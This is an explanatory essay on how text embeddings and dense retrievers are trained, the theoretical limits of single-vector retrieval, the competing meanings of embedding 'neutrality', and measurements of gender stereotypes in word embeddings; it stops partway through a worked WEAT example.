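# Why text embeddings are not neutral and how they shape what a retrieval system treats as relevant

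## How text becomes a vector and how a system picks documents with it

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text. Developers train a program, called an embedding model, to give texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together. Many search engines and question-answering systems use such a model to embed a user's query, compare the query's vector with those of their documents, and return the documents whose vectors are closest.

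The model learns from examples which texts count as close, so a system that ranks documents by closeness may carry over any patterns in those examples. It may give more weight to one publisher or one way of phrasing a question, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. Whether this happens, and what it would mean for an embedding to be neutral, depends a lot on how the system's parts work.

### From a question to a ranked list

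Most current systems follow a pattern that Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues showed to work with a fairly simple design in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). They split the articles in English Wikipedia from 20 December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each (the corpus). They ran each passage once through an embedding model, which turned it into a vector of 768 numbers, and stored the vectors in an index. All of this happens before anyone asks a question.

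When a user asks a question such as "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", the system embeds the question, scores the stored passages against it and returns the k highest-scoring ones, called the top-k, where k is usually between 20 and 100. A passage that describes Sauron as a villain can rank high even if it contains neither "bad" nor "guy". A search component that works this way is called a dense retriever.

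The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, computes a vector for each token based on the tokens around it, and a pooling step merges these vectors into one, often by plain averaging. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, points out that models silently drop any text beyond their maximum length, which is one reason to cut documents into passages. Comparing a query with every stored vector is slow when there are millions of them, so large systems search an approximate index that checks only a promising subset. This search very probably returns the true top-k, but it isn't guaranteed to.

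In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model called the generator writes an answer from the top-k passages. It does not receive a passage that ranks just below the cutoff.

Karpukhin and colleagues computed the score as a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The other common choice is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths so that only their directions matter.

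An invented example shows how much hangs on the coordinates. Suppose an embedding had only two of them, one for topic and one for register (how formal the language is). The query sits at (1.0, 0.5). Document A, at (0.9, 0.1), is closer to it on topic. Document B, at (0.8, 0.5), is a bit further off on topic but matches the query's register exactly. The dot products are:

- A: 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95
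- B: 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05

B wins. Now halve the register coordinate everywhere, in the query and in both documents:

- A: 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.9125
- B: 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.8625

A now ranks first, although only the weight given to register has changed, not the text. The order flips once the register coordinate shrinks below about 71% of its original size. The choice of formula matters too: cosine similarity puts B first under both weightings, because B points in nearly the same direction as the query. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, none labeled "register", and such a weight comes from training rather than being set by hand.

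Researchers grade the resulting lists against relevance labels, which are records of which documents answer which queries. Three measures recur:

- Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the top k.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document.
- nDCG@k adds up the relevance grades of the top k documents, each divided by log₂(rank + 1), and divides the total by the best total any ordering could reach.

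Choices made before embedding, such as where to cut a document into passages, affect what the system finds. Baidya cut documents at topic boundaries instead of at a fixed length. With very short passages of 16 tokens, this raised nDCG@10 by 0.090 for one model and 0.075 for another.

### What training puts into the numbers

Developers usually start an embedding model from a language model that has already been pretrained, meaning it has learned which words tend to go together by predicting missing or upcoming words across a huge body of text. Pretraining alone produces poor embeddings. In the scores Baidya collects from MTEB, a standard set of embedding tests, plain BERT (the language model that Karpukhin and colleagues built on) averages 38.33, lower than the 41.97 for GloVe, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector. MPNet, a similar model to BERT that has also had contrastive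 training, averages 57.78.

Contrastive training shows the model a query together with a document that matches it, the positive, and some documents that supposedly don't, the negatives. It then adjusts the model so that the query's embedding moves towards the first and away from the rest. The standard loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small, is InfoNCE. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it under that name. In the form now usual, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) also uses, the loss for one query is

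$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s(q,d^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(q,d^+)/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(s(q,d_i^-)/\tau)}$$

Here q is the embedding of the query, d⁺ is the embedding of the positive, and d₁⁻ to d_K⁻ are the embeddings of the K negatives. The function s is the similarity score, usually cosine. The exponential function is written exp, and log is the natural logarithm. The temperature τ (tau) is a positive number that controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. Training averages L over many queries.

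The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right document in a multiple-choice test with K + 1 options. Suppose the positive scores 0.8 and a single negative scores 0.7. With τ = 1 the fraction is about 0.52, barely better than chance, and the loss stays high. With τ = 0.05 it is about 0.88. Training pushes each negative's score down in proportion to its share of the denominator, so at a low temperature most of the push goes to the few negatives that score almost as high as the positive.

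Van den Oord and colleagues proved that the best possible exponentiated score is proportional to p(d | q) / p(d), which is how much more often a document appears with this query than it appears in general. This ratio describes the training pairs, so if formal questions come with formal answers in those pairs more often than chance would predict, a match in register raises the score, and the loss is working as designed. The proof assumes that negatives are drawn at random and that the score can take any value. Real models meet neither condition exactly, so the result is better read as the direction in which training pushes the score.

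The choice of negatives therefore matters as much as the choice of positives. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 questions and, for each question, used the positive passages of the other 127 as negatives, which takes almost no extra computation. Training with these negatives doesn't reward a trait that all positives share, because the negatives have it too. It can reward that trait when the negatives come from the wider corpus. Karpukhin and colleagues also added one such passage for each question, a hard negative that contains many of the question's words but not the answer.

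Hard negatives are risky because an unlabelled near miss may be a good answer. Developers mostly use a model's scores to filter out such cases. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes a retriever for images of document pages, accepts a candidate as a negative only if an existing embedding model scores it below 95% of the positive's score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, ignore any candidate that scores more than 0.1 above the positive. These filters probably remove many real mistakes, but they also mean that a model's similarity scores help determine which documents the retriever learns to push away from a query.

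The best-known source of positives is MS MARCO, which Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) built from 1,010,916 questions in the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Bing picked about ten passages for each question, and human editors marked the ones they used to write an answer, but they did not have to mark every passage they could have used. Other collections contain questions and answers but no passages. For three of those, Karpukhin and colleagues ranked passages with BM25, a keyword formula, and used the highest-ranked one containing the answer as the positive, so the new model's training examples depended on an older method's rankings.

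Language models increasingly write the training data. Zhang and colleagues had one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models produce about 150 million training pairs. For retrieval, the model received a document and five candidate characters, chose the character most likely to care about the document, picked a question type and difficulty, and wrote a query from that character's point of view. Adding this data raised the smallest Qwen3 embedding model's average score on a multilingual version of MTEB from 61.21 to 64.33. *PIXELRAG* (2026), which retrieves screenshots of web pages, uses no outside labels; a language model writes every query and judges every candidate negative.

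Google's recent models are built in a similar way. For *Gemini Embedding*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with pairs of titles and passages from the web and used the language model Gemini to write queries, remove bad labels and choose hard negatives. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, and *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller open model.

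| Model | Starting point | Early training | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding, March 2025 (Lee and colleagues) | Gemini | Title and passage pairs from a web corpus | Academic datasets and synthetic data, with hard negatives |
| Qwen3 Embedding, June 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3 | About 150 million synthetic pairs | About 7 million labelled pairs, including MS MARCO, and 12 million of the synthetic ones |
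| Gemini Embedding 2, May 2026 (Shanbhogue and colleagues) | Gemini | Noisy pairs of text, code and images | Many tasks across text, code, images, audio and video, most with hard negatives |
| EmbeddingGemma 2, October 2026 (Schechter Vera and colleagues) | Gemma 4 | Copying the embeddings of Gemini Embedding 2 | Contrastive training with hard negatives |

All four teams finish by merging the weights of several saved versions of the model. EmbeddingGemma 2, in the last row, differs from the others in that about 2.3 trillion of the roughly 2.9 trillion tokens it processed in training went into stages that wholly or almost wholly taught it to reproduce a teacher model's vectors. It could therefore pick up any preference the teacher has. The final contrastive stage moves it away from the teacher, however, and Schechter Vera and colleagues found that this improved its results.

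Outsiders can't always check what data an embedding model was trained on. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a training mixture that includes datasets whose contracts forbid disclosure. The mixture matters, and *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests AI agents on choosing the negatives and balancing the sources for an embedding model while the training method stays fixed.

Baidya tested several embedding models on the same four English retrieval datasets. A multilingual version of E5, trained for retrieval, averaged 0.546 on nDCG@10, while LaBSE, trained to match sentences with their translations, averaged 0.188. Baidya attributes the gap to the training objective. The two models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but such a wide gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that all embedding models measure the same underlying similarity.

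### Keyword matching, token vectors and rerankers

BM25 is the usual yardstick for dense retrievers because it has no learned embedding. It scores a document d for a query q by adding up a contribution from each query word t:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/\text{avgdl}\right)}$$

IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, f(t,d) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length, and avgdl is the average document length in the corpus. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repeating a word stops raising the score, and b controls how much length lowers the score of a long document. BM25 has assumptions of its own, but it has only these two settings, and anyone can read them.

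Dense retrieval often beats BM25. On questions that people had typed into Google, Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever returned a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On another dataset, SQuAD, BM25 won by 68.8% to 63.2%. The researchers suspected that this was partly because SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words.

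Multi-vector models fall between keyword matching and single-vector models. The best known is *ColBERT* (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020), which keeps one vector per token. For each query token, it finds the most similar token in the document, then adds up these similarities to score the document. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) describes this as a soft form of keyword matching, because the score would count matching words if similarity were 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others. ColBERT loses less information to averaging than a single-vector model does, but it has to store many more vectors.

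A reranker takes the query and one document as a single input and produces a score for the pair, so it can compare each word of the query with each word of the document. The system can't compute anything about the pair in advance, which makes rerankers far too slow for a whole corpus. Systems therefore use them to reorder a short list that a faster method has already retrieved. Zhang and colleagues, for example, rerank the top 100 documents.

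A reranker only reorders the documents that the first stage retrieves, so if an embedding model leaves one out for a bad reason, even a perfect reranker can't recover it. In *DuReader_retrieval* (2022), a Chinese benchmark built from web search, reranking BM25's top 50 passages raised MRR from 21.03 to 56.80 (out of 100), while recall within those 50 necessarily stayed at 70.00. Replacing BM25 with a dense retriever raised that recall to 91.33.

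## What it would mean for an embedding to be neutral

Most people would call a search system neutral if it chose and ranked documents by relevance alone. This definition depends on what "relevant" means, which information scientists have argued about for more than half a century.

### What relevance means

Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, starts from the dictionary definition "pertaining to the matter at hand" and argues that relevance is a relation between a text and something else. He separates five kinds by what the text is related to. System relevance relates a text to a query through an algorithm, and topical relevance relates the subject of the text to the subject of the query. Cognitive relevance depends on what the person already knows, so a text they have read before has little of it. Situational relevance, or utility, depends on the task or decision the person faces.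 Motivational relevance depends on their goals and on whether the text satisfies them.

Suppose someone types "hemoglobin 12.5 low?" after a blood test. A review of how hemoglobin carries oxygen is on topic but doesn't answer the question. A page that gives the normal range for women answers it only if the person is a woman, because the World Health Organization's threshold for anemia is 13 grams per deciliter in men and 12 in women who aren't pregnant.

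An embedding's similarity score is a kind of system relevance. In *Contexts of relevance for information retrieval system design*, Cosijn and Bothma point out that systems traditionally match queries to documents only on the algorithmic or topical level, while users also judge relevance in other ways. Saracevic observes that designers "made relevance assumptions, and built them into the computer side". In MS MARCO, the collection of Bing questions, a label records only that an editor used the passage in an answer, not who asked the question or why.

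### Four senses of "neutral"

The word "neutral" can mean at least four things when people apply it to an embedding:

- Faithfulness: the results reflect the makeup of the corpus. If 90% of the matching documents come from one publisher, so do about 90% of the results.
- Invariance: features that should not count have no effect. If documents d and d′ differ only in such a feature, then s(q, d) = s(q, d′) for every query q.
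- Balance: groups or viewpoints get comparable treatment, either as equal shares of the top-k or as equally good results for different askers.
- Independence: the ranking does not depend on any designer's choice, so every competent team would arrive at the same one.

These standards can produce different results even in a simple case. Suppose a newspaper archive has 100 equally good editorials on rent control, 90 against it and 10 in favor, and a search for "rent control" shows ten of them. Under faithfulness, the results would be nine against and one in favor, while under balance between the two sides they would be five of each. Invariance to stance allows any mix, but over many such searches the average would be close to nine to one, because a ranking that ignores stance tends to reproduce the archive's proportions.

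A second user searches the same archive for "arguments for rent control". An embedding with no information about stance would put two editorials that differ only in stance at the same point, so a search based on it could not rank the one supporting rent control above the one opposing it. Stance should therefore affect the ranking for this query, although it should not for the first user's.

Thousands of singers fit the query "a famous singer", but the system may return perhaps ten results. The query gives almost no grounds for choosing among them, so the order depends on whatever else the vectors contain, such as how often a singer's name appeared near the word "famous" in the training text. Defining neutrality as faithfulness to English Wikipedia would favor singers whom English-speaking editors write about. Defining it as balance would require someone to choose which groups to balance,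 and ten results can't give equal shares to men and women, twenty languages and every genre at once. Ordering the matching singers at random would avoid these problems, but it would ignore how famous each singer is, which the user asked about.

Whether retrieval should be invariant to the asker's sex depends on the question. If the hemoglobin query mentions that the asker is a man, a retriever that ignored this might return the range for women and wrongly reassure him. But his sex should have no effect on the results when he asks whether his landlord may keep his deposit.

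Every ranking in these cases depends on at least one choice. The other three kinds of neutrality are possible, at least roughly, once someone has said what the search is for. A usable definition of retrieval bias therefore has to refer to that purpose. Retrieval bias is a systematic difference in what a system retrieves, tied to a feature that should not count for the stated purpose.

### The argument and its first premise

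The general case against neutral embeddings has four premises:

1. A vector of fixed length cannot keep every distinction between texts.
2. Training text, labels and design choices decide which distinctions it keeps and how much each one weighs.
3. Different purposes need different weightings.
4. A retriever applies one weighting and cuts the list at k.

If all four are true, a retriever's rankings favor some purposes, and the documents that suit them, over others.

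The first premise needs some care, because a vector has plenty of room for a short passage. A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 3,072 bytes, while a 100-word passage in plain English takes up about 600. But a dense retriever uses the vector only through its dot product or cosine with the query's vector, and this limits which combinations of documents it can rank at the top.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a version of this limit. Take n documents, each with a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents there is some query vector, also of length 1, that scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than each document outside it. The number γ (gamma) is the margin, which a real system needs because small errors would otherwise scramble the order. Then

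$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

where the binomial coefficient in the numerator counts the possible sets of k documents.

The proof begins with any two different sets S and T of size k. Some document x is in S but not T, and some document y is in T but not S. The query vector for S must score x at least 2γ higher than y, and the query vector for T must score y at least 2γ higher than x, so the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, so comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

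With a margin of 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, a million documents require at least 12 dimensions when k = 2, 425 when k = 100, and 3,296 when k = 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale systems mostly use fewer than 1,000.

These bounds apply to an ideal set of vectors, so the researchers also tested what training can reach. They dropped the language model and let an optimizer adjust the query and document vectors directly, using the correct answers. They added documents until the optimizer could no longer make every pair retrievable. With 18 dimensions, the limit was about 99 documents, although the bound for 100 documents is only 4 dimensions. A curve fitted to such small cases predicts a limit of 4 million documents at 1,024 dimensions, but this is a long extrapolation.

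They then built a dataset called LIMIT in plain English. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things a fictional person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Every query has exactly two correct answers, drawn from the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them. A small version contains only those 46 people's documents.

| Retriever | Recall@100, 50,000 documents | Recall@2, 46 documents |
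|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8% | 19.0% |

The last three rows are single-vector models at their largest size. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them at once along with all 46 documents. But BM25's lead depends on the questions and documents sharing words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score dropped by more than 89% and it fell behind most of the single-vector models.

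### Later work on the single-vector limit

Several replies accept the theorem but dispute that it explains the scores. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older result that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to rank the relevant documents first when each query has at most k of them. Each LIMIT query has two relevant documents, so five dimensions would be enough, and the models in the table have thousands.

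The five-dimensional solution's margin can be tiny. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) derives a guaranteed margin for this construction of about 10⁻²⁰ for a corpus the size of LIMIT, which is far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. But the paper's main result is that the dimension needed for nearly the best possible margin grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size, n. When every set of k documents must be retrievable, a dimension of order k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient. Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the direct optimization with the sigmoid loss instead of InfoNCE and needed far fewer dimensions, so the limits that Weller and colleagues measured by direct optimization partly reflect the training method.

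In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) distinguished whether document vectors allow accurate retrieval from whether trained models achieve it. They froze the document vectors on 20 datasets and searched, for each query, for any vector that would rank the right documents first. On nearly all of the datasets, such vectors reached an average recall above 95%, while the vectors that trained models produced from the query's text rarely reached 50%. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where judging relevance requires reasoning, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model had a recall of 0.982 on its training queries and 0.245 on new ones.

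The 95% figure shows that the capacity of the vectors isn't what limits these systems, but it doesn't show that the vectors hold distinctions in a usable form. If a query has only one or two relevant documents, random document vectors with 768 coordinates would pass the same test.

It is unclear whether training can close the gap. Weller and colleagues trained a model on LIMIT-style examples and got recall@10 no higher than 2.8%. S and colleagues used a different split of the data and raised recall@10 from about 1% to about 40%, but the model's recall@100 on MS MARCO dropped by more than 40%. Training for one notion of relevance seems to have made the model much worse at another.

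The limit does seem real for some queries. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studies queries that require several conditions at once and allow alternatives within each, such as "red or blue, and cotton or linen". It proves that for one family of such queries, a single vector needs a dimension that grows exponentially with the number of conditions, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only polynomially. This doesn't contradict the 2k + 1 result, because each query in that family has an enormous number of right documents. On ANDOR, the paper's shopping benchmark of 50,000 products, multi-vector models did about twice as well as single-vector ones even after fine-tuning. The gap remained for a model trained to produce both kinds of representation together.

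So no single vector of practical size can support every possible ranking, but in ordinary search, distinctions are lost mostly because of what the model has learned. The argument requires that distinctions be lost, but it doesn't depend on why. If the reason is usually training, the argument relies more on its second premise.

### What decides the weighting

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that a similarity score can depend on a choice made without considering similarity. They study a simple recommender model that gives each user and item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

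Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0. The model could instead store them as (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and multiply the second coordinate of every user's vector by 10. Every dot product between a user and a film would stay the same, and so would every prediction, but the cosine similarity of the two films would be 0.98.

Whether training allows this freedom depends on regularization, a penalty that keeps the learned numbers small. Steck and colleagues prove that under one common penalty, any such rescaling is an equally good solution. One extreme rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Under another common penalty, the cosines are unique, though the researchers leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, the solutions differed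 greatly in which items appeared to belong together.

The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues conjecture that deep models have similar problems or worse, but this applies less to current text embedding models than the paper's title suggests. Most of these models are trained on cosine similarity itself, which is the first remedy the paper proposes, so their scores can't vary in quite this way.

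More direct evidence for text comes from *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022), which compared the cosines of BERT's word vectors with human judgments. The cosines understated how similar frequent words were, even after the researchers controlled for words with several meanings. They traced the effect to how often each word occurred in the training data. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) is more optimistic. It links the reliability of cosine to the model's geometry, especially how far its vectors crowd into a few directions, and offers a simple check.

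The second premise is the best supported of the four. The general mechanism is contrastive training, which rewards a model for placing texts close together if they are paired in the training data. The wide gap between E5 and LaBSE also supports the premise.

### One ranking for many purposes

The editorials and the hemoglobin question show that different purposes need different weightings, and benchmarks give more examples. One part of BRIGHT gives the retriever a programming puzzle and asks for others that can be solved with the same technique. A puzzle about trains may then match one about bank notes but not another about trains. In LIMIT, S and colleagues found that a query for people who like iced tea can return people who like black tea. That result might be useful on a café's search page, but in LIMIT it is a mistake.

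The fourth premise is worded a little loosely. In a dot product, the query's coordinates weight the document's coordinates, so the weighting changes with the query. But the model always turns the same words into the same vector, so two people who type the same query get the same list, even if they want it for different purposes, unless the system adds information about them. The designer also decides whether to add such information and what to include.

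The cutoff makes small differences in score matter. When S and colleagues added a million MS MARCO passages to SciFact, a much smaller collection of scientific abstracts, recall@10 for single-vector models fell by roughly 20%. The relevant abstracts hadn't changed, but other texts scored slightly higher and pushed some of them out of the top ten.

### Whether models converge on one representation

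One objection is that designers have less control over the weighting than this implies. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between image models and language models, because they are all approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, similarity scores should depend less on who built the model as models improve.

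*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what they converge to. The dispute is mostly about measurement. Neighbor overlap compares two models on the same items by finding each item's k nearest neighbors in each model and counting how many neighbors the two lists share. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment, compare the whole pattern of similarities among the items.

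*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that such scores can rise with model size even when the models' representations haven't converged. With n items and vectors of dimension d, centered kernel alignment between two unrelated models has a baseline that grows roughly as d/n, so models with longer vectors look more alike. The baseline for neighbor overlap doesn't depend on d. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors compared, or about 1% for 10 neighbors among 1,000 items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favors deep models because they have more pairs to choose from.

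The remedy is to shuffle how items are paired across the two models, recompute the score many times, and count only the similarity above what these random pairings produce. After this correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Neighbor overlap remained, but agreement on the distances between neighbors did not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the highest score across layers can itself remove a real trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

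The surviving result, that models agree on neighbors more than chance would predict, poses a problem for the case against neutrality, because a dense retriever works entirely by finding which texts are near each other. But this overlap is much weaker than full agreement, which would make a developer's choice among good models hardly matter. Shi and colleagues also tested general vision and language models, and found that the training procedure and objective determine what independently trained models reliably agree on. Retrievers trained for different jobs can differ a lot, as E5 and LaBSE do.

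Even full convergence would not show that embeddings are neutral. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. Text models observe text, much of it from the same websites. Gröger and colleagues report that earlier work, including a 2025 study by Raugel and colleagues, attributes convergence to shared factors such as training data, scale and objectives. A representation shared by every model would be nearly independent of any one designer, but it could still link a singer's fame to the language of the fans. That bias would be harder to notice because comparing models would not reveal it.

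### Letting the user set the weighting

Another objection is that users can now state their purpose. Many recent embedding models accept a written instruction along with the query, such as "find passages that argue against this claim". The instruction changes the query's vector and therefore how much each coordinate counts. If this worked perfectly, one model could serve many purposes, and the claim that a retriever applies one weighting would be mostly wrong.

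Training can improve how well retrievers follow instructions. *Towards Better Instruction Following Retrieval Models* (2025) reports that further training on instructions raised the p-MRR of an existing retriever, e5-base-v2, by 8.2 points. p-MRR runs from −100 to 100 and measures whether documents move up or down the ranking as they should when the instruction changes. Standard retrieval quality also improved, by 14.3 points of nDCG. Promptriever, which was trained on unusually varied instructions, performed best of the single-vector models on LIMIT.

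Embedding models still don't follow task instructions reliably. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) found that models can fail even simple instructions when the test includes distractors of the same kind as the query. For example, a model told to find answers may return similar questions. The researchers suspect the cause is how developers train and evaluate these models. Further training with such distractors helped substantially and had little effect on other tasks, so the problem looks fixable.

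Two difficulties would probably remain. An instruction can reweigh the distinctions in the stored document vectors but can't restore one that the model dropped. Also, in most products the developer writes the instruction, and users who could write their own could only correct for preferences they knew about. Still, this objection largely succeeds where a system lets users state their purpose and follows their instructions well.

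### Dependence on choices is not yet bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) defines a system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people or groups in favor of others. Both conditions must hold. A credit program that turns down people who have repeatedly failed to pay discriminates systematically, but on reasonable grounds. A random fault that hurts somebody isn't bias because it isn't systematic. A credit program that marks down applicants with ethnic surnames is biased because it is both systematic and unfair.

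They also sort biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions, and would enter embeddings mainly through the training text. Some people object that the vectors then only reflect society. Technical bias comes from technical constraints and decisions, such as a short vector or a low cutoff. Emergent bias appears in use, for instance when a firm searches legal files with a model trained on everyday web questions.

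One of their cases closely resembles a top-k list. Airline reservation systems in the United States ranked connections on a single carrier above those that required a change of carrier. The rule did not refer to nationality, but foreign airlines had few domestic American routes, so their passengers often had to change carriers and their flights appeared on later screens. Travel agents booked most tickets from the first screen.

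Applied to embeddings, the four premises support "systematically" but leave "unfairly" open. They show that rankings depend on choices about data, labels and design, and that other defensible choices would have produced other rankings. Showing that a particular system is biased also requires naming its purpose, identifying a feature that should not affect rankings for that purpose, and finding people who are worse off as a result. A preference for formal prose does no harm in an archive of court judgments, where everything is formal, but in a search tool for tenants it could push the only page they would understand out of the ten results shown.

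## Social stereotypes in the geometry of embeddings

A person's sex and race should not count in most searches for someone to hire, consult or cite. Researchers have looked for traces of both in embeddings for about ten years, and they have mostly measured association, which is a difference in closeness between vectors. For example, if the vector for "nurse" had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with "she" and 0.25 with "he", "nurse" would lean towards "she" by 0.10.

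A stereotype in an embedding's geometry affects rankings only if it moves a document up or down a list. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) shows how this could happen with a hypothetical search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University. The university's directory has 127 student pages that are almost identical apart from the names. If an embedding places computing terms closer to male names than to female names, John's page would rank above Mary's.

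This is plausible because nothing else separates the pages. Suppose the name changes the score by 0.02. That would decide the order of two pages that otherwise tie, but it wouldn't change the order if one page already leads by 0.10 because it mentions the right research topic. An association can be real and still leave most rankings unchanged.

### How stereotypes get into word vectors

The early studies used word embeddings from older methods such as GloVe and word2vec. In one version of word2vec, training adjusts each word's vector so that it predicts the words around it. Two words with the same neighbors have to make the same predictions, so they end up with similar vectors even if they never appear side by side. For example, "nurse" and "midwife" both occur near "ward" and "patient". If writers also use "her" more often near "nurse" than near "surgeon", "nurse" shares more neighbors with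 "woman" and "mother", and its vector moves towards theirs, even if no text says that nursing is women's work.

Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what is expected. Counting these phrases would therefore associate "nurse" with men, but the vector for "nurse" depends on all the contexts in which the word appears and is closer to "female" than to "male".

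"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) studied a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding trained on Google News. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction, and an occupation's position along it shows whether the embedding associates the occupation more with "she" or with "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. Ten American crowd workers then rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between these ratings and the positions was 0.51, so the positions loosely match popular stereotypes. A GloVe embedding trained on web pages put the occupations in a similar order (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern is unlikely to come from the news articles or word2vec alone.

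Gender associations can also link words whose meanings don't involve gender. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and removing the gender direction from the vectors for "receptionist" and "softball" removed 67% of their similarity. Deleting names and pronouns from a set of documents would probably not remove such links.

The paper is better known for its analogies. The researchers searched for pairs of words whose vector difference points in nearly the same direction as "she" minus "he". Of the top 150 pairs, at least half of the crowd workers judged 72 appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon.

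In 2020 Nissim and colleagues pointed out that analogy programs normally exclude the words in the question from the possible answers, so "man is to doctor as woman is to x" can't return "doctor" even if that is the closest word. The search for pairs is similarly limited. It could never return "she is to doctor as he is to doctor", because a word minus itself has no direction. The 29 pairs are therefore good examples of stereotypes in the embedding but poor evidence that it favors them over even-handed answers. The criticism doesn't apply to the occupations' positions on the she-he axis, which don't involve analogies.

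### The Word Embedding Association Test

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced a more systematic measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They based it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words and names into paired categories. WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, give the association of a single word w as

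$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

This is the word's average similarity to the A words minus its average similarity to the B words. The effect size compares the two target sets:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of s over all the target words together. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Here is an invented example with two names in each set:

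| Name | Average cosine with career words | Average cosine with family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Paul | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Amy | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Joan | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.08 |

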